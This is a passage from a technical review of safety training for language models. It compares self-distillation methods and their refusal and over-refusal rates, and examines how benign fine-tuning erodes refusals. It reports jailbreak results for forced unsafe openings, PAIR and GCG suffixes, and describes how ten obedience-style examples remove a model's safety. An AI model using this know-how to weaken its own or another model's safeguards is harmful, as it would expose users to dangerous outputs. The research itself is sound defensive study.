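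$$L_{\mathrm{OPSA}}=\sum_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c_x,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_0$ is the teacher and $c_x$ is the instruction. For harmful prompts, the instruction is to refuse. For harmless ones, it is to answer directly and add no warnings.

The main runs gave equal weight to this KL divergence and to the one with teacher and student swapped. On Qwen3-0.6B, training with only the divergence shown here produced fewer harmful answers than the mixture did (11.83% compared with 15.42%), but more refusals of harmless requests (10.25% compared with 6.41%).

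The teacher is useful only if the instruction changes its behaviour. To choose an instruction, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates and calculated a teacher flip rate for each:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\text{ is unsafe and }f(c,x_i)\text{ is safe}\right], \qquad c^*=\arg\max_c\mathrm{TFR}(c).$$

Here $f$ is the frozen model's answer when it always picks the most likely token, and $N$ is the number of harmful prompts. The flip rate is the share of these prompts on which the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. The rule picks the instruction with the highest flip rate and requires no training.

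The flip rate predicted the trained model's safety well. In runs with 96 harmful prompts, 73.0% of the trained model's answers on HarmBench were harmful when the instruction had flipped 11% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers, compared with 5.1% when it had flipped 77.5%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, although Fu and colleagues report no corresponding rise. Their own figures show an average refusal rate on WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, of 0.3% with the weaker instruction and 23.5% with the stronger one. A developer who chooses an instruction by its flip rate should also measure how often the trained model refuses harmless requests.

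### A likely partial answer can have an unlikely correction

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so the text is usually likely under the student. The target at each position comes from the instructed teacher, which may prefer a token that the student finds very unlikely. For the KL divergence in the loss above, the gradient for the student's score $z_v$ is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_v}=\pi(v)-\pi_T(v),$$

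where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's distribution. Suppose the student begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" with probability 0.9 and with "I" with probability 0.1, and the instructed teacher's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. The student will probably write "Sure", which has a perplexity of only 1.11. Supervised training on that word would push its score up in proportion to 0.1. OPSA pushes it down in proportion to 0.85 and pushes "I" up by the same amount.

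*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from later in an answer. At the 118th token, the student's most likely next word was "user", the teacher's was "safety", and the KL divergence was 11.25 nats. The student had written everything before that token, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain the size of the correction.

Low-perplexity selection restricts what the model learns to say, whereas on-policy sampling restricts only which partial answers it learns to continue, so the corrections can still be large. OPSA's results are therefore not evidence that a developer can make a model safe by training it only on targets it already finds likely. The probability weighting described earlier shrinks the update when the model confidently complies and the training answer is a refusal. OPSA's update is largest in that case and close to zero where teacher and student already agree.

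### SafeChain, ThinkSafe and OPSA on five models

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe and with SafeChain, whose training answers come from a 70-billion-parameter model. For all three methods, they used prompts from the SafeChain dataset and updated every weight. Lee and colleagues had trained only small added matrices (LoRA), so their figures for ThinkSafe differ. The models were three sizes of Qwen3 and two of R1-Distill, a family that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. The safety score is 100% minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests. The reasoning score is the average of five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

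| Model | Score | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Safety | 59.8 | 71.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| | Reasoning | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Safety | 70.4 | 75.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| | Reasoning | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Safety | 83.3 | 79.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| | Reasoning | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Safety | 55.8 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
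| | Reasoning | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Safety | 67.0 | 78.9 | 90.8 | 93.1 |
| | Reasoning | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

On average, OPSA scored 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe in safety and 3.0 points higher in reasoning. It nearly eliminated the safety tax, with an average reasoning score only 0.4 points below that of the models before safety training.

Some individual results go against the averages. Qwen3-8B gave slightly more harmful answers after OPSA than after ThinkSafe (1.92% compared with 1.12%), and Qwen3-1.7B refused more harmless requests (11.86% compared with 4.61%). Much of the reasoning gain came from HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems that each model answered once. Without it, the average gain shrinks from 3.0 to 1.6 points.

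On-policy sampling may not explain the whole difference. OPSA also gives its teacher a helpful instruction on harmless prompts, which ThinkSafe does not, and it trains on the teacher's full probabilities instead of single sampled tokens. In their own comparison of ThinkSafe with on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found a much smaller gap. The combined failure rate (lower is better) was 28.9% for the on-policy method and 29.65% for ThinkSafe, with reasoning scores of 45.7% and 43.97%. The on-policy run took 37.2 hours, and ThinkSafe took about three. Adding a KL penalty on harmless answers to ThinkSafe lowered its failure rate to 26.4% and raised its reasoning score to 45.5%, in less than a tenth of the on-policy method's time.

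### Forced openings, adaptive search and depth

Fu and colleagues also attacked the trained models with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. One attack forced the model to begin its answer with unsafe text. In another, called PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote the request based on the target's answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over all attempts.

| Model | Forced opening: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | PAIR: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
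|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 49.5% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 48.8% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

OPSA resisted forced openings better than ThinkSafe on all five models, but did worse under PAIR on three of them. Results on human-written jailbreak prompts were also mixed. On R1-Distill-8B, these prompts succeeded 20.9% of the time against OPSA and 10.8% against ThinkSafe.

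OPSA's success against forced openings may seem surprising, because its corrections are concentrated at the start of the answer. Fu and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful prompts before OPSA training and compared its token probabilities with those of the instructed teacher. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary safety training, which forced openings often defeated.

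However, the peak shows where the teacher's predictions differed most from the untrained model's, not how far into an answer safety extends after training. Early in training, the student still complies with many harmful requests, so it begins many answers harmfully. The teacher then provides corrections partway through those answers. These corrections are smaller on average than those at the start, but there are many more of them, and they have much the same effect as recovery examples. As in reinforcement learning, this part of the training signal fades once the student reliably refuses.

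This explanation can't account for ThinkSafe, whose training answers had all passed a safety filter. ThinkSafe reduced the success rate of forced unsafe openings on R1-Distill-8B from 26.6% to 8.2%, so training on a model's own answers doesn't always leave its safety confined to the first few words. One possible reason for the reduction is that ThinkSafe's refusals include reasoning about the request, which the model may resume after an unsafe opening.

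These results don't show that OPSA's safety is deep in general. Forcing the first words tests recovery near the start of an answer, and recovery may be harder after a hundred tokens of harmful text. Liu and colleagues also tested OPSA with GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a suffix for the prompt. They optimised the suffix to make the model skip its reasoning and begin with a harmful, affirmative reply. On 100 harmful prompts, the original Qwen3-4B withstood the attack 79% of the time, the ThinkSafe model 88% and the OPSA model 63%. OPSA may therefore have made the model more vulnerable to an attack on its opening tokens, even though it improved resistance to forced openings on other Qwen3 models.

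### Which corrections are worth making

Liu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this kind of training. One is that the teacher can't always recover from what the student has written. They had the student write the first part of an answer and the instructed teacher finish it, then measured how often the result was safe. Early in training, this teacher rescue rate fell steeply as the student's part grew longer. An instruction to refuse has less influence once the answer has complied at length, so the teacher's later corrections may not move the student towards safety.

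The other weakness is that many large corrections have nothing to do with safety. An instructed model may prefer "handle" to "approach", for example, and distillation teaches the student that preference too. Liu and colleagues' method, EOPSA, addresses both problems. It limits the student's answers to the longest of three lengths (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which the rescue rate is at least 75%. It also trains only where the student's or teacher's preferred token signals a turn towards refusal, an assessment of the request or a mention of risk. It identifies these tokens using word lists that a language model compiles in advance.

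On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA trained on an average of 7.4 tokens per answer, compared with 797 for OPSA. The model handled 54.4% of harmful requests safely before training, 88.7% after OPSA and 91.2% after EOPSA. Its average reasoning score was 62.8% before training, 59.9% after OPSA and 61.7% after EOPSA.

EOPSA's filter does almost the opposite of selective token masking, because it keeps decisive tokens even when the student finds them very unlikely. Surprise alone is not a good guide to which tokens to keep, either. When training was limited to 2% of tokens, the rate of safe handling was 80.4% with tokens chosen at random, 85.3% with those that had the largest corrections, and 90.0% with those chosen by meaning. This supports the idea that some unlikely tokens teach safe behavior while others teach only unfamiliar wording.

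In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) change the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it a written instruction. They compare the model's activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then add that direction at one layer while the teacher runs. This teacher refuses more reliably than an instructed one, with an average ASR of 0.00% compared with 4.46% on Qwen2.5-7B. However, it also refuses harmless requests. To avoid copying that behaviour, SafeSteer restricts the KL loss to 50 tokens that the refusal direction makes much more likely, and trains on only 100 harmful prompts.

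Training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ASR from 4.59% to 1.48%, and its average score on general abilities went from 68.90% to 69.17%. Llama-3-8B's ASR fell only slightly, from 3.75% to 3.54%. The choice of tokens also affected depth. Li and colleagues found that the first token of the teacher's refusals was mostly an opening such as "I" or "Sorry". Words such as "illegal" and "harmful" became prominent when they included the first seven tokens, so the loss also covered the reasons for refusing.

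### Requests that the instruction doesn't reach

ThinkSafe drops a prompt when the refusal instruction fails to produce a safe answer. This was rare in Lee and colleagues' data, where the classifier rejected 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) found many more failures when it applied the same approach to political persuasion. The goal was for Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. After one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of the prompts had no accepted refusal. Part of the difference may come from the filter, which accepted only refusals, not other safe answers. The model's earlier safety training had probably also covered persuasion less than subjects such as weapons.

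López-Ávila and colleagues' boundary-aware self-distillation retries the failed prompts with progressively stronger instructions, which reduced the gap to 0.20%. Training on the completed set raised refusals of the targeted requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. Stronger instructions probably produce answers that the model would be less likely to give without them, so filling the gap may also mean that training has to change the model more. The researchers don't claim that the more complete data made the model safer than the data with gaps.

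Harmless examples repaired much of the damage. In one comparison, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when Qwen3-8B's own harmless answers replaced another model's. The researchers also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones on the same subject and added the model's answers to the training data. On new pairs of harmful and harmless requests, refusals of the harmless ones fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Self-written answers seem particularly useful on harmless prompts, where the aim is to preserve what the model already does.

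### When the model lacks the safe behaviour

All of these methods bring out behaviour the model already shows under some conditions. Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may not work on base models without earlier safety training, and Li and colleagues make the same point about SafeSteer. Fu and colleagues expect OPSA to help less when other training has overwritten more of a model's knowledge of safety.

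If a model produces no safe answer to a prompt, ThinkSafe doesn't train it on that prompt. OPSA does, but if the instructed teacher still complies with the harmful request, the training does little to change the student and may even reinforce its compliance. The best instruction flipped only 54% of R1-Distill-1.5B's answers from unsafe to safe. After OPSA, that model still answered 32.3% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 3.9% for Qwen3-1.7B.

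SafeSteer can fail more severely. Li and colleagues once chose its 50 tokens from Llama-3-8B's ordinary answers, without adding the refusal direction, and got mostly formatting such as paragraph breaks. Training on those tokens raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 1% to 75%. They attribute this to the model's shallow safety, which gave no usable refusal signal beyond the opening tokens.

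A poor result does not prove that the model lacks the behaviour, though. Liu and colleagues tested R1-Distill-7B on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests. It responded safely to 60.7% of them after ThinkSafe, 85.3% after OPSA and 98.1% after EOPSA. The model could evidently learn to refuse from answers written by a copy of itself, and the first two methods had brought out only part of that ability. After training on STAR-1's externally written examples, it responded safely to 99.7% but also refused 29.2% of harmless requests, compared with 14.6% after EOPSA.

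If neither instructions nor changes to its internals make a model refuse, the developer needs refusals written by people or another model. Strictly selecting for low perplexity could then remove the tokens that make those answers refusals.

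## How later fine-tuning undoes safety behaviour

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests can stop refusing after brief fine-tuning, even on harmless data. The extent of the damage depends on the data and settings used in the later training and on how strongly the model refused beforehand. In a simple model of this process, likely and unlikely safety data make refusals equally durable if both bring the model to the same level of safety. Real language models use the same weights for every task, so the variety of the safety answers and the location of the weight changes may also matter. A model that stops refusing still retains much of what it learned about harm.

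### A handful of examples, or harmless data

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ten examples could undo most of a chat model's safety training. The examples contained only harmless instructions but taught the model to present itself as completely obedient. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *LoX* that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instruction data, also weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the ten-example experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, the share of harmful requests the model handled safely fell from 100% to 0%.

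Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Datasets of general instructions weakened refusals the most. When training changed only small added matrices (LoRA), Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on seven of the models, and Dolly in 18 of 21. School mathematics and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, perhaps partly because they resemble the safety data less, but one model's compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended 26 points apart.

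### How much the training settings explain

Harsh fine-tuning settings cause part of this damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and measured an attack success rate of 15.96%. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data lowered it to 4.62%, with a similar score for following instructions. Keeping a running average of the weights during training, which holds the final model closer to the original, lowered it further to about 3%. The first two figures come from keyword matching, which may miscount some answers. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues found that a lower learning rate prevented most of the forgetting of general abilities.

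The choice of loss matters mainly in longer runs. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same harmless tasks with six different losses, then tested them with five kinds of jailbreak prompt. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the attack success rates (ASRs) were similar. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens they differed, and had risen most steeply with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a common form of preference training. Two other methods had lower ASRs on school mathematics. After 800,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 8.7% with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss, and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for an undesirable behaviour. ORPO's accuracy was lower, at 60.0% compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

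These differences are modest, however. When ASR is averaged over all training lengths, the margins of error for the six losses overlap on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, school mathematics, a penalty on KL divergence gave a higher ASR than ordinary fine-tuning (11.5% compared with 8.5%), although such a penalty should keep the model closer to its original behaviour.

Measurement errors can also exaggerate the damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness usually rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell, and after five passes the two largest models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions answered harmful requests with a single letter or word,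 and the classifier labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

Whoever does the later fine-tuning makes all of these choices, so the original developer can influence only how durable the refusals are to begin with.

### A model with one logit

A small calculation separates the effect of how likely the safety data were from the effect of how safe the model became. Suppose that a model's response to a harmful request depends on one number, the log-odds of refusing, $z=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability of refusing. At $z=0$ the odds are even. Training on a refusal raises $z$ in proportion to $1-P$, the push derived earlier for a training token:

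$$\frac{dz}{dt}=1-P=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z+e^{z}=t+\text{constant}.$$

Time $t$ here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Under safe training, $z+e^z$ therefore grows linearly with time. If someone later trains the model to comply, $z$ falls in proportion to $P$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-P=-\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Starting from a positive $z$, the time until the odds are even is

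$$T=z+1-e^{-z}.$$

Suppose one model already refuses with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.047, so a refusal is likely text for the first and unlikely text for the second. Both then receive 10 units of safety training.

| | Refusal likely at first | Refusal unlikely at first |
|---|---:|---:|
| P(refuse) before training | 0.90 | 0.047 |
| P(refuse) after 10 units | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.71 | 4.69 |
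| KL divergence from the original (nats) | 0.015 | 2.15 |
| Time to undo (units) | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The unlikely data moved the model much further, but the resulting refusals were quicker to undo. Reversal time depends only on the final log-odds of refusing (the margin), not on where the model started. With about 24 units of safety training, the second model would reach the same margin as the first, and both would take 3.9 units to reverse. Small changes in a model are therefore not necessarily fragile, since the model may already have been close to safe.

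The calculation also suggests why a few examples can undo a long period of safety training. Once a model refuses 95% of the time, training on another refusal raises $z$ by an amount proportional to 0.05, while training on a compliant answer lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.95. Training the first model for 100 units instead of 10 would lengthen the reversal time only from 3.9 to 5.7 units.

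Tests before release can miss differences in margin. Two models that refuse with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 might both refuse all 100 harmful requests in a test, but undoing their refusals would take 5.6 and 7.9 units respectively. Matching two models on a rounded attack success rate near zero is therefore not enough to compare their safety data fairly.

### What shared weights change

This model's main simplification is that it gives each request a separate number. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step that changes the answer to one prompt also changes answers to others. Training on mathematics can therefore affect refusals, which could never happen in this model.

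Suppose that the log-odds of refusing also depend on the network's general tendency to answer prompts of any kind. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions might strengthen this tendency and lower the log-odds by 3 on harmful requests too. The model that refused 95% of the time would then refuse 48% of the time, and the one that refused 84% of the time would refuse 21%. A larger margin still helps, but equal margins may not be equally durable, because two sets of safety data may produce the same margin through different weights, and later training may disturb one set of weights more than the other.

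In the model, refusal is also a single decision with a single wording, and a smaller gradient always means a smaller step. AdamW partly cancels differences in gradient size, so real safety training may slow down less than in the model as refusals become likely.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute fragility to the difference in size between the original training data and the safety data. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that gives a text high probability can encode it in few bits. When further training disturbs a model that fits several datasets, the model's fit to the smaller datasets worsens more. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the weakest spring stretches furthest:

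$$F\propto |D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{model}}\,\|\,P_{D_i}\right).$$

$F$ is the disturbance and $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$. If the original training set is 10,000 times as large as the safety set, the KL divergence from the safety data changes about 10,000 times as much as the divergence from the original training set. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity. Their proof assumes that the model fits all the datasets jointly, but developers train on them in sequence. The proof therefore supports the general idea better than any exact ratio.

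The researchers tested two consequences. One is resistance, meaning that moving a model back towards its original state should be easier than moving it forward. They saved several versions of a model during fine-tuning, collected answers from each, and trained earlier versions on later answers and later versions on earlier ones. The loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, but some gaps were tiny. In one comparison for Llama2-7B trained on safe answers, the loss was 0.273 going backwards and 0.281 going forwards. The two directions also used different texts, so part of the gap may reflect how predictable those texts were.

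The other consequence is rebound: a more strongly aligned model should return to its pretrained behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety scores dropped faster and ended up lower than those of models with less. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

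The one-logit model cannot produce this result. Under the same reversal, both models move along the same line at a speed that depends only on their position, so the one that starts safer can never end up less safe than the other. The spring formula doesn't obviously predict the result either, since a larger safety set acts as a stiffer spring. If the result holds generally, extra safety training must change something besides the margin.

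### Rebound and driving forces

One candidate is the variety of the model's safe answers. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive how a small training step changes $S$, the probability of a safe answer. For an answer of one token, and with no interaction between different tokens' scores, the change is proportional to

$$S(1-S)\left[\underbrace{-S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}+\underbrace{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\right].$$

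Here $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among the model's safe answers, $b_i$ is its probability among the unsafe ones, and $p_i$ is its share of the new training data. The driving force comes from the data and is positive when the data look more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current probabilities. With one safe token and one unsafe token, the formula reduces to the one-logit model, apart from a constant factor.

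The sum $\sum a_i^2$ measures narrowness. It is 1 if every refusal opens with the same token and 0.1 if refusals are spread evenly over ten openings. For a model that refuses 90% of the time and whose compliant answers have ten equally common openings, the rebound force is −0.89 with one refusal opening and −0.08 with ten. If the new data resemble neither kind of answer, the driving force is zero, and the refusals of the model with one opening initially disappear about eleven times as fast as those of the model with ten. Each training step lowers every token's score in proportion to its probability, so refusals concentrated on one token lose the most.

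In a full-sized model, the forces also depend on how much different prompts and tokens share weights, which Huang, Chen and Dong could not measure directly. They instead tested whether narrower safety data lead to faster loss of safety. They paired the same harmful prompts with four sets of answers, listed here from narrowest to most varied:

| Safety data | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | The same one-sentence refusal every time |
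| Diversified template | One of ten stock refusals, chosen at random |
| Standard | Safe answers written by Qwen3-8B |
| Style-diversified | Qwen3-8B's rewrites of those answers in ten styles, such as poetic or technical |

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then fine-tuned them on either unsafe answers or Alpaca's harmless instructions. The varied data produced safer models to begin with, so they compared how fast safety fell once the models were at the same level. Models trained on the narrower data lost safety faster after both kinds of later fine-tuning.

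This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of safety answers affects durability at a given level of safety. But the template refusals were much shorter than Qwen3-8B's answers, so a model trained on them learned from fewer tokens and fewer reasons for refusing, which could also explain the result. The safety tests also used the same prompts as the safety training, so the results may not carry over to new requests.

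### Narrow data and likely data

This result counts against low-perplexity selection only if likely data are also narrow, which they need not be. Selection uses the reference model's probabilities before safety training, while the rebound force depends on the model's probabilities afterwards. A fixed refusal can be quite unlikely at first, especially for a base model that has never refused anything, and become almost certain after a few training passes. Conversely, a large random sample of a model's own safe answers can be likely and still as varied as those answers usually are.

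Huang, Chen and Dong ordered the four datasets by how they had constructed them, and ordering them by perplexity would probably give a different result. Poetic and dramatic refusals are probably less likely text than Qwen3-8B's plain ones, so the more durable data in that comparison may also have been the less likely data. The templates are hard to place by perplexity because their opening may be unlikely and the rest easy to predict.

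Some ways of selecting training data make it less varied. Keeping only the most likely of many sampled answers to each prompt favours the model's most common phrasing. An instruction to refuse can have a similar effect if it replaces explanations with curt refusals. A developer could preserve more variety by sampling several safe answers per prompt and keeping ones that differ from each other, even if some have higher perplexity than the most likely answer.

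### Do larger safety updates last longer?

Another possible weakness of likely data is that they tend to change the weights less, most drastically when training also masks the unlikely tokens. Perin and colleagues tested whether enlarging a safety update makes it more durable. They took the difference $\Delta W$ between a model's weights before and after safety training, and used singular value decomposition to split it into components ordered by size. Their method, LoX, adds an extra copy of the largest few:

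$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W).$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_k$ keeps the part of the change that lies along the $k$ largest components. In the main experiment, $k$ was 6 and $\alpha$ was 1.25, which made this part 2.25 times its original size without further training. The model was a version of Llama-2-7B that had received preference training on 65,600 examples.

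| Later fine-tuning | ASR without LoX | ASR with LoX |
|---|---:|---:|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Complete obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The model could still learn new tasks with LoX, reaching 36.47% accuracy after training on school mathematics, compared with 37.07% without it. To explain why LoX helped preserve safety, Perin and colleagues mapped the attack success rate for many nearby settings of the weights. The original model was close to a boundary beyond which it became unsafe, and LoX moved it into a wider safe region.

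Enlarging the update sometimes made models worse. When Llama-2-7B had received only 22,500 examples of preference training, its ASR after fine-tuning on the obedience examples was 81.3% with LoX and 69.3% without it. One version of Mistral-7B produced nonsense at the usual setting and needed a smaller one. Enlarging every component of the update broke models sooner than enlarging only the largest few.

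Perin and colleagues' results on the amount of safety training partly conflict with those of Ji and colleagues. After later training on school mathematics, Llama-2-7B's attack success rate was 47% with the smaller safety set and 11% with the larger one. After training on the obedience examples, it was 69.3% with the smaller set and 84.3% with the larger one. More safety training therefore helped Llama against harmless fine-tuning but not against data that directly encouraged compliance. The unsafe answers in Ji and colleagues' experiment also directly encourage compliance. Mistral-7B did not show this pattern, so it may not be a general rule.

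Research on unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular knowledge from a model, tests more broadly whether changes last longer when they move the weights further. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, but fine-tuning on other pictures brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%, so the other pictures alone could not have taught the answers. Unlearning lasted longer when it had moved the weights further from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that increase this distance, and these resisted relearning better.

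Distance predicts much less in language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models. The rank correlation between distance and the amount of knowledge recovered was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. The correlation was −0.78 for their own measure, which is based on whether a change falls on weights that matter more for the knowledge to be forgotten than for the knowledge to be kept. Without the versions made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for their measure.

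The way gradients are computed may explain this. A weight's gradient includes the activity of the weight's input as a factor. If later training data rarely activate that input, the weight hardly changes, and the effect of earlier training on it remains. This protection weakens when the later data contain the forgotten material. For refusals, the equivalent would be fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers.

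Safety behaviour may be able to survive fine-tuning on harmless data with a low safety tax, meaning little loss of the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues' interference formula is symmetric, so a training step on a refusal affects a mathematics answer as much as a step on that answer would affect the refusal. Safety changes that share few weights with mathematics would therefore do little harm to mathematical ability and suffer little from later mathematics training. This suggests that a larger update helps mainly if the extra change serves safety.

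### What remains after the refusals are gone

Fine-tuning can remove refusals without erasing what the model learned in safety training. After the ten obedience examples had reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety to 0%, Zheng and colleagues trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals it had generated before the attack, and its safety returned to about 99%. They call this kind of loss spurious forgetting because the model retains the knowledge but stops applying it.

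A more controlled experiment supports the idea. Zheng and colleagues trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. After they trained it on questions about other people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Brief retraining on half of the original questions restored almost all of its accuracy on the other half. The model could not have learned those answers from the retraining, so it must have kept them. The refusal experiment had no comparable control, so it doesn't rule out that ten refusals would also have taught a model without earlier safety training to refuse.

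Huang, Chen and Dong came closer to such a control. They gave models safety training of different lengths, reversed it until each model's safety was back at its original level, and then repeated the safety training. Models with more of the initial training relearned faster, although all were equally unsafe when the repeat began. Models that had learned to give bad advice and then unlearned it also picked it up again more quickly, so retraining that appears to fix a model may leave it easy to corrupt.

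Safety training can also leave a trace in a model's probabilities after its effect on behaviour is gone. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the safe training answers had a perplexity of 3.96 under the original model. After 1,024 steps of safety training, and after the effect on behaviour had been completely reversed, their perplexity was 2.83. Some of this difference may come from lasting familiarity with the style of Qwen3-8B, which wrote the answers. Either way, a model can assign fairly high probability to safe answers and still not give them, so low perplexity is weak evidence that a previously safety-trained model already behaves safely.

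Two studies examined the internal activity of models that had stopped refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* translates the activity at each layer into token scores. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and further. Cao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the original chat models' internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, they still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

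The result was different at the last token before the answer, where the model is about to choose its first word. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in versions that had kept their refusals. The gap was smaller in models that complied more. The weakened models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but this information had less influence on how they began their answers. Safety training may have contributed little to this signal, as with the earlier classifier on Gemma-2-9B.

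Surviving traces make refusals cheap to restore, but someone has to notice the damage and want to repair it.

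## Prompts that the selected data leave uncovered

When developers choose safety data for low perplexity, they tend to discard the prompts that the model answers unsafely. The model may then never learn to refuse some requests, a gap that would exist even before any later fine-tuning. Training on the remaining prompts can still teach it to refuse some of the discarded ones, but several experiments suggest that unusual and easily forgotten safety examples are worth keeping. Developers may be able to keep them and still train on likely text by choosing difficult prompts and then picking, for each, a safe answer that the model finds likely.

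### Training on one distribution, testing on another

In domain adaptation, a model learns from one distribution, the source, and must work on another, the target. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user. In safety training on selected data, the source is the data that pass selection, and the target is the harmful requests that selection tends to miss, such as difficult ones or ones disguised as fiction.

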